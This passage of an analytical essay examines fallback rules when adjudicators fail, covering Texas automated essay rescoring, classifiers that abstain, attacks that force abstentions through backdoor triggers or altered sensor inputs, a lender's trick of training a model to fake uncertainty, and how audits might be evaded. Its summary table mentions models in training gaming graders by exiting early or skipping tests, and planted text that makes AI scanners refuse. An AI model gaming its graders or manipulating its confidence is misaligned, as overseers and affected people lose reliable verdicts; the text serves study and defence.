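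Suppose the district values an improved score at B dollars and expects an improvement with probability q. Asking is worthwhile when

qB > 50(1 − q).

If a higher score is worth $200 to the district, it should request a rescore whenever the chance of improvement is above 20%. At $1,000, the threshold falls to about 5%. Like Augur's validity bond, the fee doesn't rise with the stakes, so it does little to discourage a district that cares a lot about the result.

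Districts have good reasons to care about STAAR results, which feed into the A-to-F grades Texas gives its schools and, in some places, affect teachers' raises. The results can affect students even more directly. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, 22 of 59 rescored tests came back higher, and seven students went from failing English to passing, which let some of them skip a remedial class. The principal doubted that the school's mostly low-income parents would have risked their own $50 on a rescore.

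Dallas submitted 5,420 tests for review in 2025, and 35% of the scores rose. At $50 for each test whose score did not rise, the district would have owed about $176,000, or $93 per improved score. The year before, it requested reviews of more than 4,600 answers, and about 43% gained points. In Alpine, a small West Texas district, scores rose on about 37% of 79 tests. Arlington requested 4,370 reviews, according to Audacy's *Arlington ISD plans appeal of STAAR test results*. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram quotes the district's superintendent as saying that 25% of students in grades 3 to 8 had improved in the early results.

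The Texas Education Agency (2026) announced that, starting with the December 2025 tests, it automatically rescores essays when a student is within one point of the next performance level. The students for whom one extra point matters most now get a free second reading without their district having to request it. State law will require automatic rescoring from the 2027–28 school year, according to the agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*.

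### Why rescored tests aren't a random sample

Districts choose which tests to appeal, so Dallas's 35% is not the engine's error rate. An agency official told Alpine's superintendent that districts typically appeal only tests with a reasonable chance of changing. Choosing has since become easier, because districts can download students' written answers in bulk from spring 2026, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas Assessment Program Updates for the 2025–2026 School Year* (2025).

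The success rate fell as districts sent in more tests. By late July 2025, reviewers had raised the scores of about 28% of the roughly 21,600 tests submitted that year, with some reviews still pending. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports 64,489 requests in spring 2026 and more than 13,300 improved scores, a rate of about 21%. Compared with 2025, there was roughly one more improved score for every six additional requests. This would be expected if districts had sent their strongest cases first, although the two years involved different students and questions.

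The rule that scores can't fall also inflates the apparent error rate. In the random sample from 2024, the engine and human readers gave different marks for ideas on about 46% of essays, and neither consistently scored higher. If people had rescored all those essays after the engine, about 23% would have gained points for ideas and a similar share would have lost them. Counting only the gains makes a fair but imprecise scoring system look biased against students.

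In July 2025, a Texas appeals court ruled against districts that had challenged the use of automated scoring. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that a rescore can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right.

About 85% of the roughly 450 third-grade tests that Dallas submitted for rescoring received higher scores, and nearly 40% rose by at least 4 points out of 10. Across the state, about 70% of rescored third-grade tests improved. Districts' careful selection of tests could explain part of this, but increases that large suggest a problem with the original scoring. Third grade also had the highest share of automatic zeros in 2024, so wrongly coded essays are one possible cause, though the published figures don't show how many of the rescored tests had condition codes.

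In 2026, people had given the original score in 42% of the cases that improved, though they score only about a quarter of all answers. This is probably because they receive the answers that are hard for the engine to score, which are also hard for people. In 2024, pairs of readers gave the same mark 12 percentage points less often on low-confidence essays than on randomly chosen ones. A student who forced a human reading might therefore get a less predictable score and still need a rescore.

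San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports the state's preferred statistic, that under 0.5% of written answers on the spring reading tests changed score, out of more than 3.2 million students' tests. Most answers were never rescored, so this figure can't show how many scores were wrong.

Texas avoided the selection problem on questions that ask students to type a number, word or phrase. The Texas Tribune reported in September 2026 that experts had reviewed more than 1.6 million exams for answers that deserved credit but didn't fit the original scoring rules, such as "ferst" for "first". Scores rose on about 1.7% of the exams, and some 27,200 students received extra credit. Districts hadn't chosen these exams, so 1.7% is a better guide to how often the original rules denied students credit they deserved. The figure doesn't apply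 to essays, because the scoring engine had graded none of these answers.

### Essays about violence or self-harm

The Texas engine compares an essay's features with those of earlier essays, so a violent story doesn't make it refuse as a chatbot might. A separate system, Hotline Direct, lets designated school staff see answers flagged for potentially troubling content.

Schools that use general-purpose language models as graders could face refusals, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to judge even ordinary passages about COVID-19. There seems to be no published count of how often such models refuse to grade student essays. The closest study found a different failure, with models mostly overlooking harmful content when they scored essays. *Can Large Language Models Differentiate Harmful from Argumentative Essays?* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) tested models from 2024 on 190 harmful essays, including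 racist and sexist ones, and 100 ordinary argumentative essays. Even when asked only to label each essay as argumentative or harmful, GPT-4 Turbo recognised just 46% of the harmful ones.

Kim and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 refused every request to write a harmful essay but still labelled such essays when asked, recognising 74% of them as harmful. A model's refusal to write something therefore does not reliably predict whether it will refuse to assess it. They counted refusals only for the writing requests, and other language models wrote all the harmful essays, so the results are little evidence of how a model would respond to a teenager's honest account of self-harm.

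If an AI grader refused to score a student's account of violence and the school's software recorded a zero, the student would lose marks and perhaps a chance of help, because an adult might never read the essay. Sending the essay to a teacher would be much better. Students could then add a violent passage just to get a human reader, but they would risk the teacher taking it seriously.

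## Classifiers that may decline to decide

The Texas engine sends the essays it scores with the least confidence to human readers. Researchers call this design *selective prediction* and have studied it for more than 50 years, mainly to avoid mistakes. Newer work considers people who want the classifier to abstain. An outsider can alter a case until the classifier's confidence drops, and an operator can train a classifier to report low confidence for people the operator would rather not serve.

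### When abstaining is worth it

A *classifier* is a program that puts each case into one of a fixed set of classes, such as "malware" and "safe". Most classifiers also give each class a probability, and the highest of these serves as the *confidence score*. In *selective prediction*, the operator sets a threshold, and the classifier abstains on any case whose score falls below it. Researchers measure its performance by *coverage*, the share of cases it decides, and *risk*, the error rate on those cases. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if the scores separate right answers from wrong ones well.

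The share of questions a model answers and its accuracy on those questions can each mislead without the other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare two imaginary language models in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first model gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but it gives right answers to only 4.95%, compared with 72%. As with the judges' missing verdicts, the ranking depends on whether an abstention counts as right or wrong.

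The best threshold depends on what an abstention costs. Suppose that a wrong verdict costs the operator 1, a right one costs nothing and an abstention costs c, an arrangement that *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) calls the zero-one-c loss. If the likeliest class has probability m, choosing it is wrong with probability 1 − m, so a verdict costs 1 − m on average. Abstaining is cheaper when

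1 − m > c, which is the same as m < 1 − c.

This is *Chow's rule*, after a 1970 paper by Chow. If c is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the same example. With two classes, m can't be below 0.5, so the classifier should never abstain if an abstention is more than half as bad for the operator as an error.

Now suppose that a scanner with c = 0.2 gives a file an 83% chance of being malware. The score is above 0.8, so the scanner blocks the file. If the attacker alters the file to lower the score to 0.79, the scanner abstains, although "malware" is still by far the more likely class. To get a verdict of "safe", the attacker would have to push the probability of malware below 0.2. Neural networks usually add up evidence on a scale of log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and on that scale the score must move about 11 times as far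 to produce the false verdict as to produce the abstention. The scanner guards against false verdicts by abstaining on scores between 0.2 and 0.8, so an attacker who wants an abstention only has to move the score into that range.

The damage is small when measured by Chow's rule. If the file really had an 83% chance of being malware, the operator's expected loss would have been 0.17 from a verdict and is 0.20 from the abstention, a difference of 0.03. But operators are likely to estimate c, the loss from abstaining, from ordinary cases, for example as a few minutes of a reviewer's time. An abstention that someone forces because the fallback rule benefits them may harm the operator far more than that.

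*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) demonstrated an attack that changes a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted labels, so an operator who monitors only accuracy would not notice it. The attack works even if the attacker can only ask the classifier for labels and knows nothing about its internals.

### What an abstention reveals

Under Chow's rule, a classifier abstains near its *decision boundary*, where it switches from one class to another. Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, finds that this is the best place to abstain if the attacker already knows the classifier and wants to nudge a case across the boundary. It is the worst place if the attacker is still looking for the boundary, because each abstention shows that the boundary is close, and the attacker can then keep halving the range in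 which the boundary must lie.

If the classifier abstains at a fixed rate, the number of queries an attacker needs to locate the boundary to within an error of e grows with d/e, where d measures how complicated the classifier can be. If it abstains near the boundary, the number grows only with d log(1/e). With d = 10 and e = 0.001, that is about 100 queries instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The same search also finds the band where the classifier abstains, which helps an attacker who wants an abstention.

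*When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) analyses applicants who alter their details to get a better decision. A decision-maker who accounts for this when choosing when to abstain is never worse off for having the option, however large the penalty for abstaining, because they can always choose never to abstain. The result doesn't cover a decision-maker who calculates an abstention threshold from honest cases and then doesn't change it.

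### Robustness tests that reward abstentions

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier fail. To test a classifier against such inputs, researchers set a budget ε, the largest change an attacker may make. For images, ε usually limits how much the brightness of any one pixel can change. The researchers then search within this budget for the most damaging change to each test image. The classifier's *robust accuracy* is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every change the search tries.

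Several studies of classifiers that can abstain count an abstention on an altered image as a success, using a measure called robust accuracy with detection. This makes sense if abstentions do no harm, because the classifier has avoided a false verdict. But the measure also gives full credit to a classifier that abstains on every altered image, and anyone who wanted an abstention from that classifier could easily get one by altering the image.

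Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, were apparently the first to penalize such abstentions when measuring robustness. They tested an existing method, CCAT, on the MNIST set of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel's brightness to change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. CCAT had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5% and abstained on only 1.82% of unaltered digits. But for 99.3% of the test digits, some change of at most 0.02 per pixel, a twentieth of the limit, made it abstain.

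Their replacement is the *total robust loss*. For each test case, the attacker chooses the change that costs the operator most, and the loss is the average of those costs:

L = E[ max over x′ of cost(x′) ],

where x′ is any version of the case within the budget. The cost is 0 if the classifier gives x′ the right label, 1 if it gives a wrong label and r(s) if it abstains, where s is the size of the change. Chen and colleagues consider two forms of r, both of which charge most for abstaining on small changes:

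- The *step* cost is 1 for changes up to a chosen fraction of the budget and 0 for larger ones.
- The *ramp* cost is (1 − s/ε)^t, which falls gradually from 1 to 0. With t = 2, abstaining on a change of half the budget costs 0.25.

Their own method, CPR, searches near each input for a version that the underlying classifier would label differently, and abstains if it finds one. These are the losses on MNIST with a budget of 0.4, where CPR uses a classifier trained on altered digits.

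| Abstentions that cost something | CCAT | CPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only those on unaltered digits | 0.245 | 0.096 |
| Those on changes up to 0.02 (step) | 0.994 | 0.097 |
| Those on changes up to 0.04 (step) | 1.000 | 0.098 |
| All, with smaller changes costing more (ramp, t = 2) | 0.955 | 0.187 |

The first row reports the older measure, since 0.245 is the error rate at 75.5% robust accuracy. CCAT fails on about a quarter of the digits by that measure, and on nearly all of them when abstentions on tiny changes also count as errors.

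CPR's advantage is much smaller on harder images. When the attacks were larger than those in training, it cut the loss by at least 60.8% on MNIST compared with the best alternative, but by only 7.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Its loss there was still about 0.78. In one MNIST test, with a budget of 0.3 and the t = 2 ramp, CPR did worse than some older methods because it tends to abstain on large changes, and that ramp penalises such abstentions more than the others. The search also slows every verdict.

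Large changes are a bigger weakness than these losses suggest. With the full budget of 0.3, the researchers' own attacks made one version of CPR abstain or err on 99.6% of the test digits. Only about 4% were errors, so the attacker could force an abstention on nearly every digit. The step and ramp functions assign little or no loss to most of these abstentions. That is reasonable for a road sign defaced so badly that nobody could read it. But a malware author can change a file as much as they like if it still runs, and they gain as much from the fallback rule after a large change as after a small one. If every abstention carried a flat loss of 0.2, that version's loss would rise from about 0.04 to about 0.23. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other penalties for abstaining are possible and leave them for later work.

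### Robust classifiers can still misjudge their own confidence

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared several forms of *adversarial training*, in which a classifier learns from altered images, and found no reliable link between resistance to attack and better confidence scores. On CIFAR-10, a newer method called IKL-AT had an average accuracy of 69.90% across unaltered and attacked images, compared with 68.05% for the standard method. But its score for accepted errors across all thresholds, where lower is better, was 8.00 compared with 7.85. The gap is small, and another method improved on both measures, so robust accuracy seems to be a poor guide to whether confidence scores will be better or worse.

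The effect on coverage was easier to see. To keep the error rate at 5% under attack, an operator using one of three strong methods could have accepted verdicts on only 18% to 26% of the images.

The attacks in this benchmark tried to cause wrong labels, so the results mostly concern confident errors that pass the threshold. The researchers' own method, EV-AT, raised average accuracy to 71.84% and lowered the error score to 6.52. EV-AT makes the classifier less confident about attacked images that it would otherwise get wrong, which leads to more abstentions. This is a sensible defence against false verdicts, but it helps an attacker who wants an abstention. EV-AT also trains the classifier to keep its confidence steady when an image changes, which should make abstentions harder to force. The benchmark didn't include attacks meant to force abstentions, so it can't show which effect is stronger.

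### Attacks that swamp the people behind the classifier

*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) showed that an attacker can deliberately make a classifier abstain. The paper studied classifiers with a *certifier*, a program that tries to prove that no small change to the input would alter the label. If the certifier can't find a proof, the system abstains and uses its fallback.

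The attacker adds examples equal to 1% of the training data. Each contains a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of the image, and has a random label. The classifier can't learn a stable answer for images with the square, so the certifier can't prove one. In one test on handwritten digits, the share of images with the square that could be certified fell from 92.3% to 15.7%. For images without the square, it fell only from 92.1% to 91.5%, so an operator who tested the system on clean images would probably miss the problem. The effect varied a lot with the training method, and the largest drop was 95 percentage points.

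Lorenz and colleagues imagine an app store that sends uncertified apps to human reviewers. An attacker could hide the trigger in a software library that many honest developers use, leaving the reviewers with a large number of harmless apps to check. Like the phrases that made safety filters block harmless requests, this attack obstructs other people's work, but the apps are held for review instead of being refused.

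A more recent experiment measured the cost of such a flood. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, tested a monitor for an AI agent that schedules engine maintenance. The underlying model predicts how long an engine will last, so it isn't a classifier, but the monitor abstains in much the same way. If the prediction is physically implausible, for example because an engine's remaining life seems to have gone up, a human planner takes over. The monitor normally passed 8% of decisions to a planner, at an average cost of $3.60 per decision in staff time. When the researchers altered the sensor readings to cause as many abstentions as possible, it passed on 96.1%, and the average cost rose to $43. These figures imply that each case a planner handles costs about $45.

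They offer no tested defence, but point out that the attack is easy to notice because requests for help become almost constant instead of occasional. That doesn't help much if the attacker needs only one abstention, on one engine. Even so, the monitor was clearly worth having. When an attacker tried to cause wrong decisions through both the sensors and the documents the agent read, an agent with only a defensive prompt cost $587 per decision, compared with $55 for an agent with the monitor and a second check on its decisions.

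### How a lender could fake uncertainty

The operator can also want the model to abstain. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Rejecting them openly would leave a record that regulators could check for discrimination, so the lender trains its model to look unsure about them instead. Each abstention looks like caution, but the lender then sends the applicants to a slow review with demanding paperwork, and many give up.

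The researchers call their version of this attack Mirage. The lender starts with an honest model and adjusts its scores until they are *calibrated*, which means that the model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, and so on. The lender then picks a target group and trains the model further. For everyone else, the training rewards confident right answers as usual. For the target group, it pushes the model towards a nearly even split in which the right class stays slightly ahead. If there are C classes and the lender chooses a margin b, the right class should get a probability of

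b + (1 − b)/C,

and each of the others (1 − b)/C.

In the loan test, the classes were "will repay" and "won't repay", and b was 0.2, so the targets were 0.6 and 0.4. The model still predicted correctly for about 94% of the target group, but it was now trained to report 60% confidence, well below the 0.8 threshold from the earlier example. The lender still has an accurate prediction for its own use, and an audit of accuracy finds nothing wrong. Without the margin (b = 0), accuracy on the group fell to 51%, which an ordinary audit would catch.

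Rabanser and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets. The last two columns compare the model's confidence with its accuracy. The next part of this section explains how an auditor measures the gap between the two.

| Task | Target group | Share of data | Accuracy before → after | Average gap before → after | Gap at the targeted confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting artificial points | A rectangle within one class | 5.3% | 97.62% → 97.58% | 0.033 → 0.091 | 0.372 |
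| Recognising objects (CIFAR-100) | Willow trees | 1.0% | 83.98% → 83.92% | 0.066 → 0.182 | 0.585 |
| Estimating age from faces | White men | 22.9% | 56.91% → 56.98% | 0.067 → 0.173 | 0.329 |
| Predicting loan repayment | Under-35s with credit scores below 600 who want a home-improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.71% → 91.78% | 0.009 → 0.029 | 0.114 |
| Predicting income above $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.02% → 84.93% | 0.011 → 0.023 | 0.092 |

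Accuracy never changed by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Accuracy within the target groups was just as stable, so checking each group separately wouldn't have helped.

### Auditing the confidence scores

Mirage leaves a trace because the model is right far more often than it admits. To look for this, an auditor needs a *reference dataset*, a set of cases with known answers. The model makes a prediction for each case, and the auditor sorts the predictions into bins by confidence. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

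ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|,

where n_m is the number of cases in bin m and N is the total. The audit, called Confidential Guardian, looks at the bins one by one and fails the model if any gap exceeds a set tolerance.

Lenders are unlikely to hand over their models, and a dishonest lender could make up the scores. The audit therefore uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove the results came from the model it has committed to, without revealing the model. This also prevents the lender from switching to a different model during the audit.

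This is practical for small models. Each loan case took 0.42 seconds on a laptop, so the 9,000 reference cases would take about an hour. The face model needed an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per image. At that rate, its 4,741 reference images would take 18 days and require about 6 terabytes of communication, although an auditor could use faster machines or fewer images.

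The auditor also has to choose a tolerance. Rabanser and colleagues mention 0.01 to 0.03 as a possible range for the average gap. At 0.03, the dishonest loan and income models would both pass, while the honest models for the other three tasks would fail. Checking individual bins works better, since the gaps of 0.114 and 0.092 stand out. But each bin needs many cases. If a model is right 60% of the time and a bin holds only 20 cases, the measured accuracy will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, so an honest model could fail by chance. Rabanser and colleagues advise auditors to first measure how large honest models' gaps are on similar data, and to treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate, not as proof of cheating.

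A careful lender could also make the gap smaller. Setting b = 0.5 raises the target confidence in the loan test to 0.75, still below a threshold of 0.8, and reduces the gap from 0.114 to 0.073. Some of the target group would then score above the threshold and get a decision, so the discrimination would be less thorough.

One result suggests that the tests may make detection look easier than it would be. Willows are 1% of the CIFAR-100 images, so changing the model's confidence on them alone could raise the average gap by at most 0.02, but it rose by 0.116. Unless the researchers calculated the gap differently from their formula, the extra training must have changed the scores of many other images. A lender who changed only the targeted scores would raise the average gap by less, which would make the change harder to detect. The researchers prove that such a change is possible by showing how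 to build a network that alters the scores in a chosen region and nowhere else.

### What happens if the lender influences the reference data

The audit can find a problem only among the kinds of people in the reference data. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the target group from that data, the signal weakened on every dataset. With the whole group removed, the model looked only slightly underconfident, probably because Mirage also affects people who resemble the group.

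The researchers say the reference data can come from the auditor or, in secret, from the lender. The second option takes fewer resources but relies on the lender to choose representative cases. They suggest it only for less adversarial settings, and the loan figures show why. About 194 of the 9,000 reference cases belong to the target group. The model's confidence for this group is around 0.34 below its accuracy, but the gap in their bin is only 0.114, presumably because the bin also holds people for whom the model's low confidence is warranted. If those other people have no gap, there must be about 380 of them. The lender could then bring the bin's gap below 0.03 by leaving out roughly four-fifths of the target group, or about 155 people. The zero-knowledge proof would still be valid, because it verifies only the calculation, not the choice of cases.

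Even if the auditor supplies the data, the lender shouldn't see it before committing to a model. Otherwise, the lender could train the model to be confident about those particular cases and unsure about everyone else in the group. The auditor also doesn't know which group to look for. A random sample of 9,000 applicants would contain only about nine people from a group that made up 0.1% of applicants, too few to produce a clear gap.

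The auditor may have the most trouble finding out whether each person in the reference data repaid a loan, because people who gave up during the review never got one. The longer the lender keeps a group out, the less it will know about how reliably that group repays. The auditor would need records from other lenders or from before the practice began, and either might cover somewhat different people.

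A lender can also evade the audit without changing the confidence scores. The audit checks the scores on reference cases, but not whether the lender applies the same threshold to everyone. A lender with a perfectly calibrated model could still label an applicant with a score of 0.95 "uncertain". To rule this out, each applicant would need a proof that the committed model had produced their score and that the lender had followed its published threshold.

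The lender could also make the model's uncertainty real. If it collected less information about some applicants, for example by not asking under-35s for their rent history, even a model that hadn't been manipulated would be less confident about them, and its scores could still be calibrated. The model would also be less accurate for that group, so comparing accuracy across groups, which misses Mirage, might reveal this. But the lender could truthfully reply that it had less information about those applicants.

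## Choosing a fallback rule

Like the traders who bought far-fetched shares on Augur, a lender that trained its model to look unsure would profit because the fallback rule pays more than a verdict would. A designer can rarely stop people from causing non-answers altogether, but can choose what each party receives when one occurs.

### The eight cases side by side

| Case | Who gains | How the non-answer comes about | What the fallback pays | Repair tried | Is forcing documented? |
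| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Augur's betting markets | Holders of unlikely outcomes, and creators who sold the likely one | The question conflicts with its own expiry time | An equal share for every outcome | Invalid shares that people can trade | Yes, though the creator's intent is an inference |
| AI systems that settle bets | Traders who expect to lose | Sources are missing or disagree | Half the pot, a refund or a human vote | Sending doubtful cases to people | Only possible |
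| Graders in training | The model in training | Code exits early, skips tests or makes a broken tool call | Full marks, or an escape from a low score | Patching the bug, or scoring the failure as a fail | Yes, at OpenAI and Cursor |
| Language-model judges | Developers of tested models, and sellers of judges | The judge refuses to grade sensitive material | The answer drops out of the average | Publishing refusal counts, labelling the gaps by hand | Only possible, since the known refusals were accidents |
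| Malware scanners | The attacker | A comment asks for help with weapons | The file passes unread if a refusal counts as "no finding" | Searching for such comments, adding other checks | Attempts yes, successes no |
| Other people's AI systems | Rivals, and anyone who wants the system to stop | A test string, a planted document or a false alarm | The victim's work stops | Disabling the string, filtering the input | Yes, against a Wikipedia bot and in experiments |
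| Essay scoring | Students who expect a kinder human reader | An unusual essay lowers the engine's confidence | A human reading, or a zero | Automatic rescoring near a boundary | Only possible |
| Classifiers that abstain | Attackers, and operators avoiding certain applicants | Altered inputs, or training that lowers confidence | A slow review | Auditing the confidence scores | Only in experiments |

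The clearest successes come from training, where a model makes a huge number of attempts and each one costs almost nothing to run, whereas a student gets one attempt and can't see the engine's confidence. The source of the payoff also differs. A trader's gain on Augur was another trader's loss, while a training reward is a number that the developer can set as low as necessary. The party that causes the failure may be the one under judgment, an outsider or the operator, so a rule that removes the gain for one of them can give it to another, as quarantining every refused file does.

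### Why no fixed split is safe

Suppose that A and B are waiting for a verdict on which of them gets a fixed sum, which we can call 1. A wins all of it with probability p, so the verdict is worth p to A and 1 − p to B on average. If there is no verdict, the fallback rule gives A a share s and B the rest. A non-answer then changes A's expected payment by

s − p

and B's by

(1 − s) − (1 − p) = p − s.

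The two changes always add up to zero. A gains from a non-answer if s is above p, B gains if s is below p, and neither gains if s equals p.

Suppose A has an 80% chance of winning a $1,000 dispute (p = 0.8) and the fallback splits the money evenly (s = 0.5). B expects $200 from a verdict and $500 from a non-answer, so B should be willing to spend up to $300 to make the adjudicator fail. A failure would lower A's expected payout by $300, even though A has the better case.

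Moving the split only changes who benefits. Setting s to 0.8 would make this dispute safe, but B would gain in any dispute that A was more than 80% likely to win, and A would gain whenever its chance was lower. The operator can't set s separately for each case, because that requires an estimate of p, which is roughly what the failed adjudicator was supposed to provide.

A cost for forcing a non-answer helps, but it has to be large. If causing a non-answer costs A an amount k_A and B an amount k_B, both measured as shares of the sum, a split is safe when p lies between s − k_A and s + k_B. With an even split of $1,000 and a cost of $5 to either party, the split is safe only when p is between 49.5% and 50.5%. For it to be safe at every p from 0 to 1, k_A must be at least s and k_B at least 1 − s, so the two costs together must be at least as large as the whole sum, which is far more than it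 costs to write a comment in a file.

The incentive can disappear if the parties disagree about p. If A thinks its own chance is 60% and B thinks A's chance is 40%, both prefer a verdict to an even split. I wouldn't rely on this, because someone who deliberately breaks an adjudicator probably knows their case is weak.

The operator can make the fallback another decision that A also wins with probability p, so that s equals p on average without anyone having to know p. Texas comes close to this in its essay scoring, because human readers gave almost the same average score as the engine on the essays it scored with the least confidence. The operator can also penalize whoever caused the failure.

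The remaining option is to withhold some of the money. If p is A's chance of winning and the fallback pays A a share a and B a share b, neither party gains by forcing a failure as long as a is at most p and b is at most 1 − p. Paying each party $200 of the $1,000 is safe whenever A's chance is between 20% and 80%, and paying them nothing is always safe. The withheld money shouldn't go to the operator, who would then profit from failures. This rule also makes blackmail possible. If neither party receives anything, a party with a 10% chance of winning gives up only an expected $100 by forcing a non-answer, while the opponent loses an expected $900 and might pay to prevent it. Withholding the payoff is much easier in training, where a score of 0 takes no money from anyone.

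### Deciding for one side

A rule that always decides for the same side sets s to 0 or 1, so only the favoured side has a reason to cause a failure. The rule therefore suits cases where that side can't make the adjudicator fail. It also suits cases where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, such as when a filter must stop passwords from leaking.

European law has a fallback rule for slow officials. Article 13 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), usually called the Services Directive, covers permits that businesses need to offer many kinds of services. The authority must fix a reasonable period for dealing with applications and publish it in advance. If it doesn't respond within that period, the law treats the permit as granted. Without this rule, an authority that wanted to keep a business out could ignore its application without ever giving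 the reasons that the directive requires for a rejection.

The directive also limits what an applicant can gain from delay. The period starts only when the applicant has submitted all the documents. In a complex case, the authority can extend it once, for a limited time, if it explains why before the original period ends. Countries can choose a different default where an overriding public interest, including the legitimate interests of third parties, justifies one. Deemed approval is therefore a poor precedent for cases in which a wrong approval would seriously hurt someone else.

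It is a better precedent for operators who gain from their own system's failures, such as a firm that leaves a claim unpaid whenever its model times out. (The directive excludes financial services.) If the firm had to pay any claim it hadn't answered within 30 days, it would have a good reason to fix the timeouts. The precedent doesn't fit cases where the applicant can cause the silence. One sentence in an application is unlikely to stop a permit office from working, but it might stop an AI adjudicator, and deemed approval would then be an ordinary fail-open rule. The operator could copy the directive and start the clock only once the system had read the file, though a dishonest operator could then claim that the file was unreadable.

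### Deciding against the party with the burden of proof

Another option is to decide against whichever party has to prove its claim. Peterson and colleagues give an example from TradeSports, where people bet on whether North Korea would fire a missile that landed outside its airspace before the end of July 2006. North Korea did so on July 5, and many US government sources confirmed it, but the contract required confirmation from the Department of Defense. The department hadn't given any, so TradeSports ruled that the conditions had not been met.

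This rule suits cases where the party with the burden of proof also controls the evidence. A job applicant who uploads an unreadable certificate can upload a better copy, and gains nothing by leaving it unreadable. But an opponent who can hide or obscure the evidence benefits from doing so. Someone who had bet against the missile launch would have gained from anything that kept the Department of Defense quiet until August.

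*When In Doubt, Abstain* shows how the rule can discourage cheating. In its model, applicants can exaggerate their scores at a cost that rises with the square of the exaggeration, and they gain nothing from an abstention, just as with a rejection. True scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and applicants above 0 deserve approval. Suppose that exaggerating by one point costs exactly as much as an approval is worth. If the classifier never abstains, everyone between −1 and 0 exaggerates and gets approved. If it abstains on all reported scores between −1 and 1, no unqualified applicant can gain by exaggerating enough to be approved. However, everyone with a true score between 0 and 1 then has to exaggerate to get the approval they deserve.

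That result depends on applicants gaining nothing from an abstention. If an abstention leads to a review worth even 5% of an approval, an applicant with a true score of −1.2 benefits from exaggerating by 0.2 to reach the band where the classifier abstains, because they lose only the equivalent of 4% of an approval by exaggerating that much.

### Splits and refunds

An even split favours the party with the weaker case. It suits sums too small to fight over and failures that neither party can cause.

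A refund favours whoever's position has got worse since the bet. Suppose A put in $600 and B put in $400 when A's chance of winning was 60%, and that chance has since risen to 80%. B's position is now worth $200, so B gains $200 from a refund, compared with $300 from an even split. Refunds therefore work best for failures discovered before the odds have changed much.

Checking a market's question before anyone bets can catch flaws early. Binance's *Augur Design Flaws* suggests having validators stake their own tokens on a market's wording before it opens, and requiring creators to set the settlement time a fixed period after the event ends. Either measure would probably have caught the flaw in the ether market before anyone bet, but neither would help with a source that disappears later.

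### Running the same adjudicator again

A retry is usually the easiest way to get a second decision, and it suits random failures. If 1% of calls fail independently, three in a row will fail in one case in a million. A case that fails three times therefore almost certainly contains something that stops the adjudicator, unless the whole service is down.

Retries favour a party that can see a bad verdict coming and stop it. Suppose party A has a 20% chance of winning, each run is a fresh draw, and A can abort a run it is about to lose. With one retry, A's chance of winning rises to 36%. With three it rises to 59%, and with no limit A is certain to win eventually. An operator can prevent this by hiding partial results until the run is over and limiting the number of retries, but it then needs another rule for cases that still have no verdict.

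Courts have the same problem with *mistrials*, trials that a judge ends without a verdict. In the United States, the usual fallback is a new trial, most commonly after a jury fails to agree. A prosecutor whose case is going badly might therefore prefer a mistrial to a verdict. In a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Oregon v. Kennedy* (1982), Justice Stevens lists some possible reasons: to get a more favourable jury, to repair a weak case and to see the defendant's evidence in advance.

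Kennedy was on trial for stealing an oriental rug. A witness for the prosecution said that he had never done business with the Kennedys, and the prosecutor asked, "Is that because he is a crook?" The judge granted Kennedy's request for a mistrial. Kennedy was convicted at a second trial, and he argued that this trial had violated the constitutional ban on trying a person twice for the same offence.

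The Supreme Court disagreed. If a defendant asks for a mistrial, the state can try them again unless the prosecutor was trying to provoke that request. Other misconduct doesn't prevent a retrial, even if it was serious enough to justify the mistrial. The majority considered intent a workable test, and worried that a broader ban would make judges reluctant to grant mistrials, since each one might end the prosecution for good. Justice Powell added that courts should rely mainly on objective facts, because a person's intent may be unknowable. In this case the prosecutor had not asked a series of improper questions, had resisted the mistrial, and had seemed surprised by the request. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but thought it "almost inconceivable" that a defendant could prove such an intent.

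The case supports allowing retries in general but denying a retry to a party that caused the failure in order to get one. The majority's worry about judges also applies to AI. If every refusal had drastic consequences, an operator would be tempted to make the adjudicator give a verdict when it had no basis for one.

The analogy breaks down over intent, because a developer can score early exits as 0 without having to prove it. An operator can also repeat a case in ways that a court can't, for example by removing the suspicious text and using a copy of the model that has no record of the first attempt, whereas a prosecutor can't forget the defence's evidence. But somebody who uploads files anonymously can come back under another name, while the prosecutor in a retrial still represents the same state.

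### Asking a second adjudicator

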